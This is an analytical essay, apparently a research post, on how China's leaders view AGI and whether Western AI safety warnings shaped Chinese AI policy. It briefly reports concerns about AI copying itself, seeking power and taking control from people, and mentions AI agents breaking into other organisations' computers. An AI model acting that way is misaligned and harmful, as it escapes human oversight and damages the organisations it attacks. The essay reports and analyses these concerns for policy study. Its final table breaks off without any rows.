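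The lack of central spending is weaker evidence than it seems that China's leaders don't see AGI as a decisive prize. Many American officials believed in a race to AGI, yet the US government left private companies to train frontier models. But those companies could afford to do it. Alibaba's Lin Junyang said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If the Chinese government thought AGI would be decisive, it would have to close some of that gap itself, most obviously by pooling chips.

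China's government is building a national computing network, but Chan cites the head of the National Data Administration, who presents it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres. Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent. He also thought a government racing to AGI would have let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible.

Chan's other test was open release, where the evidence is less clear. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could stop companies from publishing their models, so officials must have considered the risks of releasing Kimi K3 and its predecessors acceptable. They may have done so because the models weren't dangerous enough to withhold. A British and American government assessment rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models as well behind those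 of the best American ones. Even a state that badly wanted AGI could let its companies publish models that would teach the leading laboratories little. A better test would be whether Beijing allows the open release of a Chinese model that is clearly ahead.

Officials have begun to prepare for that. In talks with companies in the summer of 2026, the commerce ministry discussed limits on the most advanced models, open or closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The limits might apply only to future models. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed letting companies release basic tools after a simple filing, while barring the most sensitive models from public release or keeping them inside China. Asia Society reports that the heads of Chinese laboratories have so far told visitors that the government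 is not pressing them to close their models. The export rules the ministry drafted in October also largely spare open-source technology. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an October column in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is allowing the outflow for now while showing that it could stop it.

Growing secrecy around AI is the change that points most towards China's leaders seeing AGI as a decisive prize. A person familiar with the summer talks told Reuters that officials had raised the idea of making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund AI startups. In April the planning ministry had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders.

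Much of this has a simpler explanation than AGI. Chinese officials could have wanted tighter control of AI because they feared cyberattacks, or because the US had just imposed controls of its own. Two people familiar with the talks said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, Anthropic's hacking-capable model, and feared that Washington might use it against China. Washington had also briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June.

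On balance, the evidence suggests that China's leaders see AI as an extremely important general-purpose technology. Rendall and colleagues likewise concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence". The evidence for this view was stronger in 2025, before officials began to treat the best models as something to guard.

### Could they be hiding it?

Julian Gewirtz, a China specialist who served in the Biden administration, has said that the public emphasis on applications could be meant to hide an AGI effort. Sheehan replies that nobody can rule this out. But he expects AI Plus to be the Party's largest push to mobilise scarce money, chips, talent and official attention. Because it directs these resources towards applications, applications are probably the real priority.

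Chan adds that if Beijing is trying to hide an interest in AGI, it is doing so poorly. The term appears in official documents and in the names of several state-backed institutes, and founders discuss AGI in interviews without any apparent trouble from the censors. This shows that the subject isn't forbidden, but it doesn't rule out a secret project, because a government could let people talk about the goal while hiding how urgently it was pursuing it.

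The armed forces are the obvious place to look for such a project, but outsiders know little about them. On 21 January 2025 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu, who has held the rank of major general, designed the military's first large computer war-gaming system. Rong and Hu mostly use the English abbreviation "AGI", so there is little doubt about what they mean. They write that AGI would disrupt war more than mechanisation did, that people might be unable to control it, and that China must guard against a surprise attack by an enemy that has it.

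Rong and Hu take AGI more seriously than any of the civilian plans do, but they do not describe it as a decisive prize. They give no date, and an editor's note beside the article says that whenever people think they have covered 90 per cent of the distance, they find they have barely passed 10. They also expect AGI weapons to spread easily and start a new arms race, which seems inconsistent with a lasting advantage for whoever builds AGI first. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in the military press, where later articles mostly covered practical matters such as using DeepSeek. That could mean the subject became secret or that few officers were interested.

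China's politicians would be silent about AGI whether they were hiding a project or were not focused on it, but a secret project should leave signs among researchers and in the supply of chips and electricity. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. A secret Chinese AGI project would probably also need some of the country's best AI researchers, who would leave their companies and stop publishing. It would use enough chips and electricity that it might be visible to suppliers or in satellite images, and Chinese companies would find their own shortages getting worse for no obvious reason. If the leaders were not focused on AGI, researchers would keep publishing and the chips would stay spread among companies, as they apparently have.

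Hiding a national priority would also make it harder to achieve in China, because leaders rely on local officials and companies to respond to announced goals. A small secret project could do without local officials and might leave no visible trace, but with a few thousand chips it would have little chance of beating the American laboratories.

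## Which Western safety arguments reached China, and what they changed

Some Western writers whose work reached China argued that the first country to build very capable AI would dominate the rest, which gives a government a reason to hurry. Others warned that such AI might escape human control and even cause human extinction. These warnings can make a government more careful, but they can also backfire by drawing its attention to how powerful AI could be (an "attention hazard").

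Both messages reached China, but that alone is little evidence that they influenced official decisions. Publishers translate texts they expect to sell, and a citation shows only that somebody read the text. To credit a text with a decision, we would need a later official act containing something from the text that the drafters are unlikely to have found elsewhere.

### Warnings in Chinese, 2014 to 2019

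In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much smarter than people might pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and that nobody could then stop it. CITIC Press, part of a state-owned conglomerate, published a Chinese edition in early 2015. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave similar warnings to a far larger audience. Hawking opened an account on the Chinese social network Weibo in April 2016 and quickly gained more than two million followers. A year later he told a technology conference in Beijing, by video, that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

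Pan Yunhe and Deng Zhidong, who pressed for a national AI programme in 2016, mentioned these warnings without endorsing them. The warnings were a mild attention hazard because they helped make AI sound important to readers who ignored the argument, though AlphaGo had the same effect much more strongly.

No known government document of the period cites Bostrom. Xi Jinping's televised New Year address for 2018 offers a little evidence about his own reading. Viewers spotted two popular AI books on the shelves behind him: Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*, which explains machine learning, and Brett King's *Augmented*, about how technology will change daily life. Neither is mainly a warning about AI. Aides probably arranged the shelves, so the books may only show what they wanted people to think Xi was reading.

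Few people at Chinese institutions took part in Western safety work at this stage. Jeffrey Ding found that only one of the more than 150 people at the 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, which produced a well-known set of AI principles, worked at a Chinese institution. He was Andrew Ng, the American head of Baidu's AI research. The Future of Life Institute, an American safety organisation, had funded 37 researchers, none of them at Chinese institutions. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the same university in Hong Kong. Ding thanked Brian Tse for these points. Tse later founded Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that has since done most to connect the Chinese and Western safety communities.

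The Asilomar principles reached China through a book on national AI strategy that Tencent's research institute and a think tank under the industry ministry published in November 2017. The book discussed the principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells", presumably a reference to the spell that restrains the Monkey King in a classic Chinese novel. A representative of the Supreme People's Court attended the launch seminar, so the ideas reached at least one official body. But the dean of Tsinghua's law school told the seminar that people should embrace AI and not worry about it too much.

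The book appeared four months after the State Council's AI plan, so it cannot have influenced the plan. Its authors also gave safety a national purpose, which was for China to go "from being a follower to being a leader" in AI legislation and in dealing with AI's problems. Chinese officials have made similar arguments since.

Robin Li of Baidu rejected the warnings. In March 2019 he told the advisory assembly that AI could not surpass and dominate humans and never would, according to China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019). He said this while proposing that the government organise research on AI ethics, which to him, and probably to most Chinese officials at the time, was about privacy, fairness and public trust.

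Two months later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published AI principles with several universities and an industry league that included Baidu. One principle encouraged research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (not the electronics executive of the same name), led the drafting. The principles were not binding, but they show that a state-backed institute considered the subject respectable more than three years before ChatGPT.

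### From scientists to officials, 2023 to 2025

After ChatGPT's release, Western warnings reached China faster and at a higher level. Bit Wise reports that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse interviews with Sam Altman or the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

| Date | Event | Who carried the argument | Officials it plausibly reached | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
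| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Chinese signatories, including Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin | None directly | Nothing visible |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | British government | Science ministry | China endorsed a declaration on catastrophic risk |
| March 2024 | Scientists' dialogue in Beijing | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | State Council advisers | Joint red lines, with no legal force |
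| July 2024 | Party plenum | Unknown, perhaps academic advisers | Central Committee | Call for a system of AI safety oversight |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Experts on a standards committee | Internet regulator | Loss of control entered official guidance |
| About January 2025 | Safety commitments by 16 Chinese companies | Industry bodies | Probably the industry ministry | Voluntary promises |
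| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Leading universities and institutes | Government sponsors | A Chinese counterpart to foreign safety institutes |

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its Chinese signatories included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who ran an AI institute at Tsinghua. In July, Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI might bring a risk of human extinction. Neither man set government policy, but they made it harder for Chinese officials to dismiss such fears as American.

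After a visit to Beijing that began at the end of May 2023, Elon Musk said he had discussed AI's dangers with senior leaders and understood that China would start regulating it. He later added that he had told them a superintelligence could threaten the government's own power. If his account is accurate, no other Western warning on record reached China's leaders as directly. But the internet regulator had published its draft rules for generative AI seven weeks before he arrived, and it loosened them within six weeks of his leaving.

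Wu Zhaohui, the vice science minister, represented China at the Bletchley summit that November. China and 27 other countries signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signature is good evidence that the argument had reached a ministry and that Beijing was willing to endorse it publicly. It is weaker evidence that Beijing was persuaded, because the invitation also gave China a place at a meeting that some Western politicians wanted to keep it out of. Two weeks earlier, China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative, which already called for AI to remain under human control.

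Chinese and Western scientists had meanwhile begun meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, and helping people to design weapons of mass destruction. The participants included Xue Lan, a counsellor of the State Council who could take the argument into the government, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang told an audience that month that 95 per cent of research spending on nuclear plant equipment reportedly went on safety. He asked whether 10 or 15 per cent of AI research spending should go on safety, since AI "may also lead to human extinction".

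Official talks went less well. When American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety. According to Singer and Sheehan, the Chinese team was mostly foreign affairs officials with other priorities, and the talks stalled.

In July the Central Committee's plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The call appears in a passage on public safety that also covers food, medicines, biological hazards and cybersecurity, so the drafters could have written it without reading any Western warning. A month earlier, Xi had written to Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua who helped to convene the scientists' dialogues, to praise his teaching and research. The letter shows that the leadership respected a leading advocate of AI safety, but not that Xi had taken his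 advice.

The best evidence that Western ideas entered an official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee linked to the internet regulator published that September. In it, the committee warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Self-replication and power-seeking are standard concerns of Western safety researchers, and the Beijing dialogue had listed both six months earlier. The committee's experts may have taken them from the dialogue, from Concordia AI's reports or directly from Western papers, but probably not from older Chinese policy. The committee also worried that AI would become self-aware. Rendall and colleagues call it a common misconception that AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous, so the drafters apparently mixed Western research with more popular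 fears.

The framework is guidance that companies can ignore without penalty, and the company commitments are also voluntary. Singer and Sheehan note that the commitments closely resemble those that developers from around the world made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign. Such a close resemblance is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show how much the companies have spent on keeping their commitments.

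The same doubt applies to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched during the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer and Sheehan think its claim to strong government support is credible. But it is a network of existing institutions, and it has announced no funding close to the £100 million Britain gave its own safety institute at the start. That July, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a more technical framework, with thresholds for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. The laboratory is state-backed, so some public money in China now pays for work on extreme risks, though the amount is unclear.

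### What Xi meant by "loss of control"

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google to warn about AI, spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, as did Premier Li Qiang. Hinton compared developing advanced AI to raising a tiger cub. A year later, Xi used the phrase "loss of control" at the same conference, but the timing alone doesn't show that Hinton's speech led to Xi's.

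Rebecca Arcesati is more cautious in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech. She thinks his distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks might show concern about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before, gave human control a wider meaning, including people's ability to keep judging and deciding for themselves. She finds no clear sign that the leaders share the Western safety community's fear of misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. The 2025 edition of the governance framework sorts risks into similar categories, so Xi's speechwriters may have taken his terms from Chinese experts who had read Western experts.

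Xiaomeng Lu offers another motive in the same forum. China wants foreign customers and a leading role in AI governance, and more than 200 prominent scientists and politicians had called for international red lines the year before. Chinese leaders therefore gain by expressing such concerns, whether or not they hold them.

Fears about AI and jobs are a useful comparison because they spread in China without foreign advocates. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, describes them spreading over two years from ordinary people to policy specialists and, as far as he can tell, to senior officials. Fear of human extinction from AI has not spread in this way. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found high levels of optimism among policymakers and the public. Even the sceptics Fu (2025) surveys in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* complain mainly about hype,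 wasteful projects and lost jobs, with safety as one concern among several.

### The race message

The best-known text on the AI race is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He came from the safety community, having worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a lead of a few months could then be decisive. He wanted the United States to win partly for safety, because a country well ahead could slow down and be careful without losing its lead.

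That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Heads of American AI laboratories wrote in similar terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. It also cites his vision of an "eternal 1991", which is unlikely to have reassured readers in Beijing, since 1991 was the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

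Chinese technology media covered Aschenbrenner's essay soon after it came out, but no known Chinese policy document cites it or the commission's proposal. The best evidence that these arguments had readers in China is indirect. Di Dongsheng, the Renmin University professor, knew the argument for a decisive lead and rejected it. If Paul Triolo is right that Chinese leaders thought the United States was racing towards AGI, the race message raised AI's priority for them somewhat, though the chip controls had been a similar signal since 2022.

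In public, Chinese writers mostly treat talk of an AI race as propaganda. Ding Gang's *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025) calls American fear of Chinese AI the latest instalment of a drama that has run since the Cold War.

### Is the race story American?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has worked on existential risk at Cambridge for many years, argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting world dominance is almost entirely the work of "US-associated actors". He finds little sign that China's government is behaving this way. He also thinks that if Americans keep repeating the story, China may start to race out of fear.

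Some evidence supports his view of who benefits. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, cites a report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a threat. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that Amodei's deadline has moved from 2026 or 2027 in his January 2025 essay to 2028 in a later Anthropic essay.

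The best reply is that people in China were talking about an AI race before Aschenbrenner was. Transformer itself recounts that American alarm began in 2017, in response to the State Council's AI plan. Robin Li had invoked the Manhattan Project in 2015, and Zhu Songchun compared AGI to the atomic bomb in March 2023. American Affairs notes that some Chinese researchers, especially at startups, share the American view of AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh also concedes that AI may eventually advance enough for a leader to keep its lead permanently, in which case an American official who waited for proof that China was racing might find out too late.

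The reply shows that China is a serious competitor with its own ambitions, but not that Beijing has adopted the idea of a race to permanent dominance. The State Council's target for 2030 is a leading industry, and the leaders gave neither Li nor Zhu the crash programme he wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the story he describes, but his phrase "almost entirely" gives too little weight to the Chinese scientists and founders who have told a version of it to get money.

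### One essay with both messages

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a long essay asking AI companies to slow down and proposing a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would need China's cooperation. In the same essay he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and urged Washington to keep restricting chips, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Altman and Musk said they agreed with him about slowing down.

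Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied within two days that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts said that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China. This reading had some basis, since Amodei had asked for both a slowdown and chip controls in the same essay. Other experts, quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), borrowed the safety community's argument that winning a race would not protect the winner from AI's dangers.

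Chinese officials acknowledged the risks. That same weekend the minister of state security published an essay on six dangers of AI, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). One was a threat to the security of the political regime, a concern that did not come from Western scientists. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing also released an updated AI risk framework while rejecting the American plan. Outside the government the response was milder. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, describe Chinese specialists as sceptical of a slowdown, much as many Americans are, but not opposed to one in principle.

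Later in September, during Xi's visit to the United States, the two governments held what China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called their first AI Dialogue. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). Xie said the countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". American AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers that summer, so the governments had recent incidents to discuss as well as safety arguments.

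None of this has persuaded Beijing to develop AI more slowly. On 2 December Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018 and still advises the government, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He wanted rules that make AI trustworthy without holding it back (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

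## The argument that China's recognition was independent, premise by premise

People who think warnings about AI do little to start a race can point to China, whose government took up AI with little visible help from the safety community. Their argument needs five premises:

1. China made AI a national priority before safety messaging could have moved its leaders.
2. Demonstrations such as AlphaGo, commercial success and American policy were the triggers.
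3. The safety community had no important indirect influence, through American policy or through the laboratories.
4. What China's leaders recognised is the thing that the attention hazard concerns.
5. Other states would behave as China did.

If all five premises are true, states notice AI by themselves and the attention hazard is small. But the argument fails if any premise is false. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third.

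### 1. China made AI a priority before the warnings could have moved it

The dates mostly support this. Xi gave his speech on robots a few weeks before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the leadership had decided on a national AI plan by the summer of 2016. Nearly all the safety community's contacts with Chinese institutions came later.

Still, "could have" is too strong. Pan Yunhe and Deng Zhidong both knew of the warnings when they asked for a national programme in 2016. A safer claim is that the warnings were available but persuaded no one influential. The main evidence is that the 2017 plan contains none of the safety community's distinctive arguments, unless its undefined phrase "robot alienation" is one.

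How strongly this silence supports independence depends on how likely it would have been if the warnings had mattered. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of the plan's silence was 0.9 if China acted independently and 0.5 if the warnings had influenced it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so even odds of independence would become 1.8 to 1, a probability of 1.8/2.8, or about 64 per cent.

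The result changes a lot with the assumptions. All the figures below are invented, and the chance of silence under independence stays at 0.9.

| Chance of silence if the warnings had influence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 20% for independence | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% | 53% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 53% | 82% | 95% |

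The top row is probably the most realistic. Officials did not mention AlphaGo when they presented the plan, although AlphaGo had probably helped to prompt it. Since they left out a Go match that much of the country had watched, they were very unlikely to credit an Oxford philosopher.

A second silent document would add less evidence than the first. If the two silences were independent, the ratio would be 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, and even odds would become a probability of 76 per cent. But the people who wrote China's AI documents had the same superiors and followed the same conventions, so if one document was silent, another was likely to be silent too.

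The plan's silence about the warnings is not evidence for or against influence that came through DeepMind. Even if the safety community helped create AlphaGo, and AlphaGo impressed Chinese officials, the drafters would have had no reason to mention the warnings. The probability of silence is therefore 0.9 with or without this influence, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

### 2. Demonstrations, commerce and American policy were the triggers

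There is evidence from the time that China responded to these triggers. Within weeks of AlphaGo's match, Chinese officers held a workshop named after it. Within eleven weeks of ChatGPT's release, Beijing's city government promised to support rivals to it. Each round of American chip controls brought more money or more pressure to buy Chinese chips. There is no comparable evidence that any warning from the safety community affected Chinese spending.

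A sceptic could reply that people need ideas to interpret a demonstration. A program that wins at Go can look like a clever toy or a step towards superintelligence. DeepMind's own ambition fitted the second view. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the host recalled that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had planned to solve intelligence and then solve everything else. Hassabis called AlphaGo "maybe the start of the modern AI era". If Chinese officials saw the match that way, they might have got the idea from people who had been warning about superintelligence.

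However, the Chinese texts suggest that Pan and the officers at the workshop saw AlphaGo as a useful new engineering method. The officers discussed command decisions, and Pan used AlphaGo as an example of what large amounts of data could do.

The list of triggers also leaves out scientists who wanted grants and a science ministry that wanted to stay relevant. But these were domestic influences, so adding them makes China's recognition look more independent.

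### 3. The safety community had no important indirect influence

This premise is very hard to defend, because the laboratories behind AlphaGo and ChatGPT both had roots in circles that worried about AGI.

In 2010 few investors were interested in AGI. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, wanted to build it with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg took him to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel and his venture firm put £1.4 million into DeepMind and became its first major investors, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023).

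Several of the people involved were openly afraid of AI. Legg talked candidly about its risks in a 2011 interview with LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. In August 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, told a conference in Copenhagen that superior machines would wipe people out, according to the blog post *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). His fund later bought about 1 per cent of DeepMind.

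Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is the clearest case. Around 2012 he told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars so people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed them there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Hassabis's warning about AI had led Musk to fund its development, a small-scale example of the attention hazard.

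But DeepMind's backers had other motives too. LessWrong's *Book review* of the Mallaby biography reports that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in it, and that by late 2012 he thought it too expensive and too mainstream to invest in further. LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organisations, lists the venture firm Horizons Ventures and the entrepreneur Scott Banister among DeepMind's owners. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" and presents him as a scientist who mainly wanted to understand the world.

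The founders' concern about risk was probably sincere. When they sold the company, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money than Google but refused the conditions, so they chose Google. The conditions may not have been the only reason, because Hassabis also thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality.

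The circle around Yudkowsky therefore gave DeepMind an introduction, some money and some of its ideas about risk. Only part of this depended on warning the public. In 2010 the people who feared AGI and the people who wanted it went to the same conferences, so Yudkowsky could have introduced Hassabis to Thiel even if nobody had issued public warnings.

Fear played a larger part in founding OpenAI. Metz and colleagues describe a party in July 2015 at which Musk argued with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, about whether AI would destroy humanity. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, and they founded OpenAI by the end of the year. Musk also had a grudge, because he had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and lost it to Google. Altman wanted to build AGI when few respectable people would discuss it, and later said, "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream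 AGI was in 2014" (Fortune, 2025).

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Microsoft became OpenAI's main backer in 2019. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 and then left to help found Anthropic. He had ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If so, a rivalry between two laboratories with roots in the safety community influenced which month ChatGPT came out.

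### Would AlphaGo or ChatGPT have come much later?

By 2012 large companies wanted deep learning, independently of DeepMind. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto published their work on AlexNet, the image-recognition program. Baidu offered them $12 million to move to Beijing. Hinton turned it down and organised an auction, where Google, Microsoft, Baidu and, briefly, DeepMind bid. He stopped the bidding at $44 million, when only Google and Baidu were left. A Chinese company was therefore willing to pay tens of millions of dollars for three researchers more than three years before AlphaGo's match in Seoul.

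Metz and colleagues write that most researchers had expected AI to need another ten years to win at Go. Those researchers had probably not expected a rich company to put a large team on the problem, so their forecast may overstate how far ahead DeepMind was. Facebook was also developing a Go program by late 2015. Without DeepMind, another company might have beaten a champion two or three years later, though this is a guess.

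OpenAI is harder to replace. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and Google had chatbots that it had not released. But according to Yang Zhilin, Google never put a large effort into language models. Around 2019, DeepMind also underestimated how much models would improve with size. Anthropic had a similar chatbot in 2022, but its founders came from OpenAI, so without OpenAI, Anthropic probably would not have existed either. A chatbot as good as ChatGPT might then have reached the public one to three years later than ChatGPT did.

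The safety community may also have slowed the release of new models. AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing them before ChatGPT, and some of that caution probably came from people who worried about risk. Nobody knows whether the community's net effect up to 2022 was to make public chatbots arrive sooner.

Mallaby leans towards the view that a race between laboratories was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, because Mallaby's evidence suggests that Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China. The reviewer is probably right about how this race began, but the 2012 auction suggests that some race would have started once deep learning worked.

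The chip controls are a second route of indirect influence, though Washington would very likely have imposed some limits without the safety community. The premise should therefore say that the safety community had an important indirect influence, but mainly on when things happened.

### 4. What China recognised is what the attention hazard concerns

The argument can slide from AI to AGI without anyone noticing:

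- China took up AI without needing a warning.
- So states can see for themselves how important advanced AI is.
- So states already understand what AGI would mean.
- So telling them about AGI adds nothing.

The argument links its first and last steps by using "advanced AI" in two senses. The evidence for the first step concerns AI in factories, hospitals and police cameras, while the last step concerns a belief about AI that China's leaders probably do not hold.

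In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say the case for racing rests on the belief that AGI is a near and decisive prize, and on the assumption that some rival is racing or likely to. In a footnote, they consider someone who expects great benefits from AI but no decisive advantage for the winner. They don't count this as a reason to race, because a race needs a finishing line and there is no such thing as a GDP race. China's 2017 plan, which set output targets in yuan, is close to the case in the footnote.

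Safety messaging might therefore spread the belief China's leaders seem to lack. The assumption about rivals is especially likely to spread. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that a country that races may convince its opponent to race too.

The premise has a reasonable defence. Landau-Taylor complained that campaigners had sped up AI as a whole, so the attention hazard was never only about AGI. A state that already has chips, data centres and trained researchers can also join a race to AGI much faster if its leaders change their minds. China was building all of these for its own reasons, so that part of the danger does not depend on what the safety community says.

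Another defence is that some Chinese advisers, such as Di Dongsheng, have heard the argument about a decisive prize and don't believe it. This is a different reason for thinking the hazard small, and it contradicts the claim that they already knew the same idea. Their disbelief may also be temporary, because an essay that predicted superintelligence was easy to dismiss in 2024 but becomes harder to dismiss as models improve.

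Critics of the safety community can make the opposite mistake by blaming warnings about superintelligence for China's AI drive. They have to explain why the resulting plans were about smart farms and care for the elderly.

### 5. Other states would behave alike

One case is enough to disprove the claim that no state takes up AI unless safety advocates draw attention to it, but it cannot show that every state would take up AI unprompted. People study China because it has the second-strongest AI industry, which also makes it an unusual case. It has huge internet companies, an academy of engineers that advises the government, planners who are always looking for technologies to promote, and a powerful rival. A country with none of these might not notice AI until someone pointed it out.

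Evidence from other countries gives the premise some support for AI as a national priority, but not for AGI. South Korea's government also put money into AI research after Lee Sedol's defeat. The four-country comparison that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite found that the governments used similar language about AI, but their visions differed enough to lead them down distinct paths. It also found that governments struggle to turn back because they need returns on their investments and have promises to fulfill.

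Interest in AGI itself is also widespread among researchers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Many governments would therefore probably have heard of AGI from their own scientists eventually, as China's did, though hearing of it is very different from treating it as a decisive prize.

The United States and Britain are harder cases for the premise. Britain had a national AI strategy in 2021, before ChatGPT, but the safety community contributed a good deal to its sudden interest in catastrophic risk in 2023. Some American officials adopted the idea of a decisive strategic advantage partly from people with links to that community. The safety community could reach these two governments most easily, but the two countries also hosted the leading Western laboratories, so it is difficult to tell whether the community's access or the laboratories'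 presence made the difference.

The cases are also not independent of each other. South Korea and China reacted to the same Go match, China studied the White House's reports, and American officials reacted to China's plan. So ten national AI strategies that followed one another within a few years are much weaker evidence than ten that governments wrote in isolation.

### Whether it would have happened, and when

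Even if all five premises were true in some form, they would mainly show that China would have recognised AI eventually. Safety messaging could still have brought the date forward.

The safety community may have advanced China's plan by less than it advanced AlphaGo, because another trigger might soon have had the same effect. Suppose that the community's help brought AlphaGo forward by 24 months (an invented figure), and that without the Seoul match, the White House reports of October 2016 would have persuaded Chinese leaders to write a plan. The reports came seven months after the match, so the community would have advanced the plan by only about seven months.

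Seven months may not sound like much, but a small advance can matter in at least three ways, again with invented figures:

- **Growth:** If a country's computing power for AI doubles every year, a start six months earlier gives it about 41 per cent more at every later date, for as long as the growth continues.
- **Safety research:** If researchers would have learned to control AGI three months before it arrived, an advance of six months means that they learn it three months too late.
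- **Rivalry:** Anyone who accepts Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of a few months could be decisive cannot dismiss a few months' advance in a state's attention as trivial.

The advantage of an early start can also fade. A country that takes up AI six months sooner gains little if it then has to wait because it cannot buy chips. Earlier attention may bring earlier regulation too.

The answers differ for the four levels of recognition. The advances in the table are guesses.

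| Level | Would it have come without the safety community? | How far the community may have advanced it |
|---|---|---|
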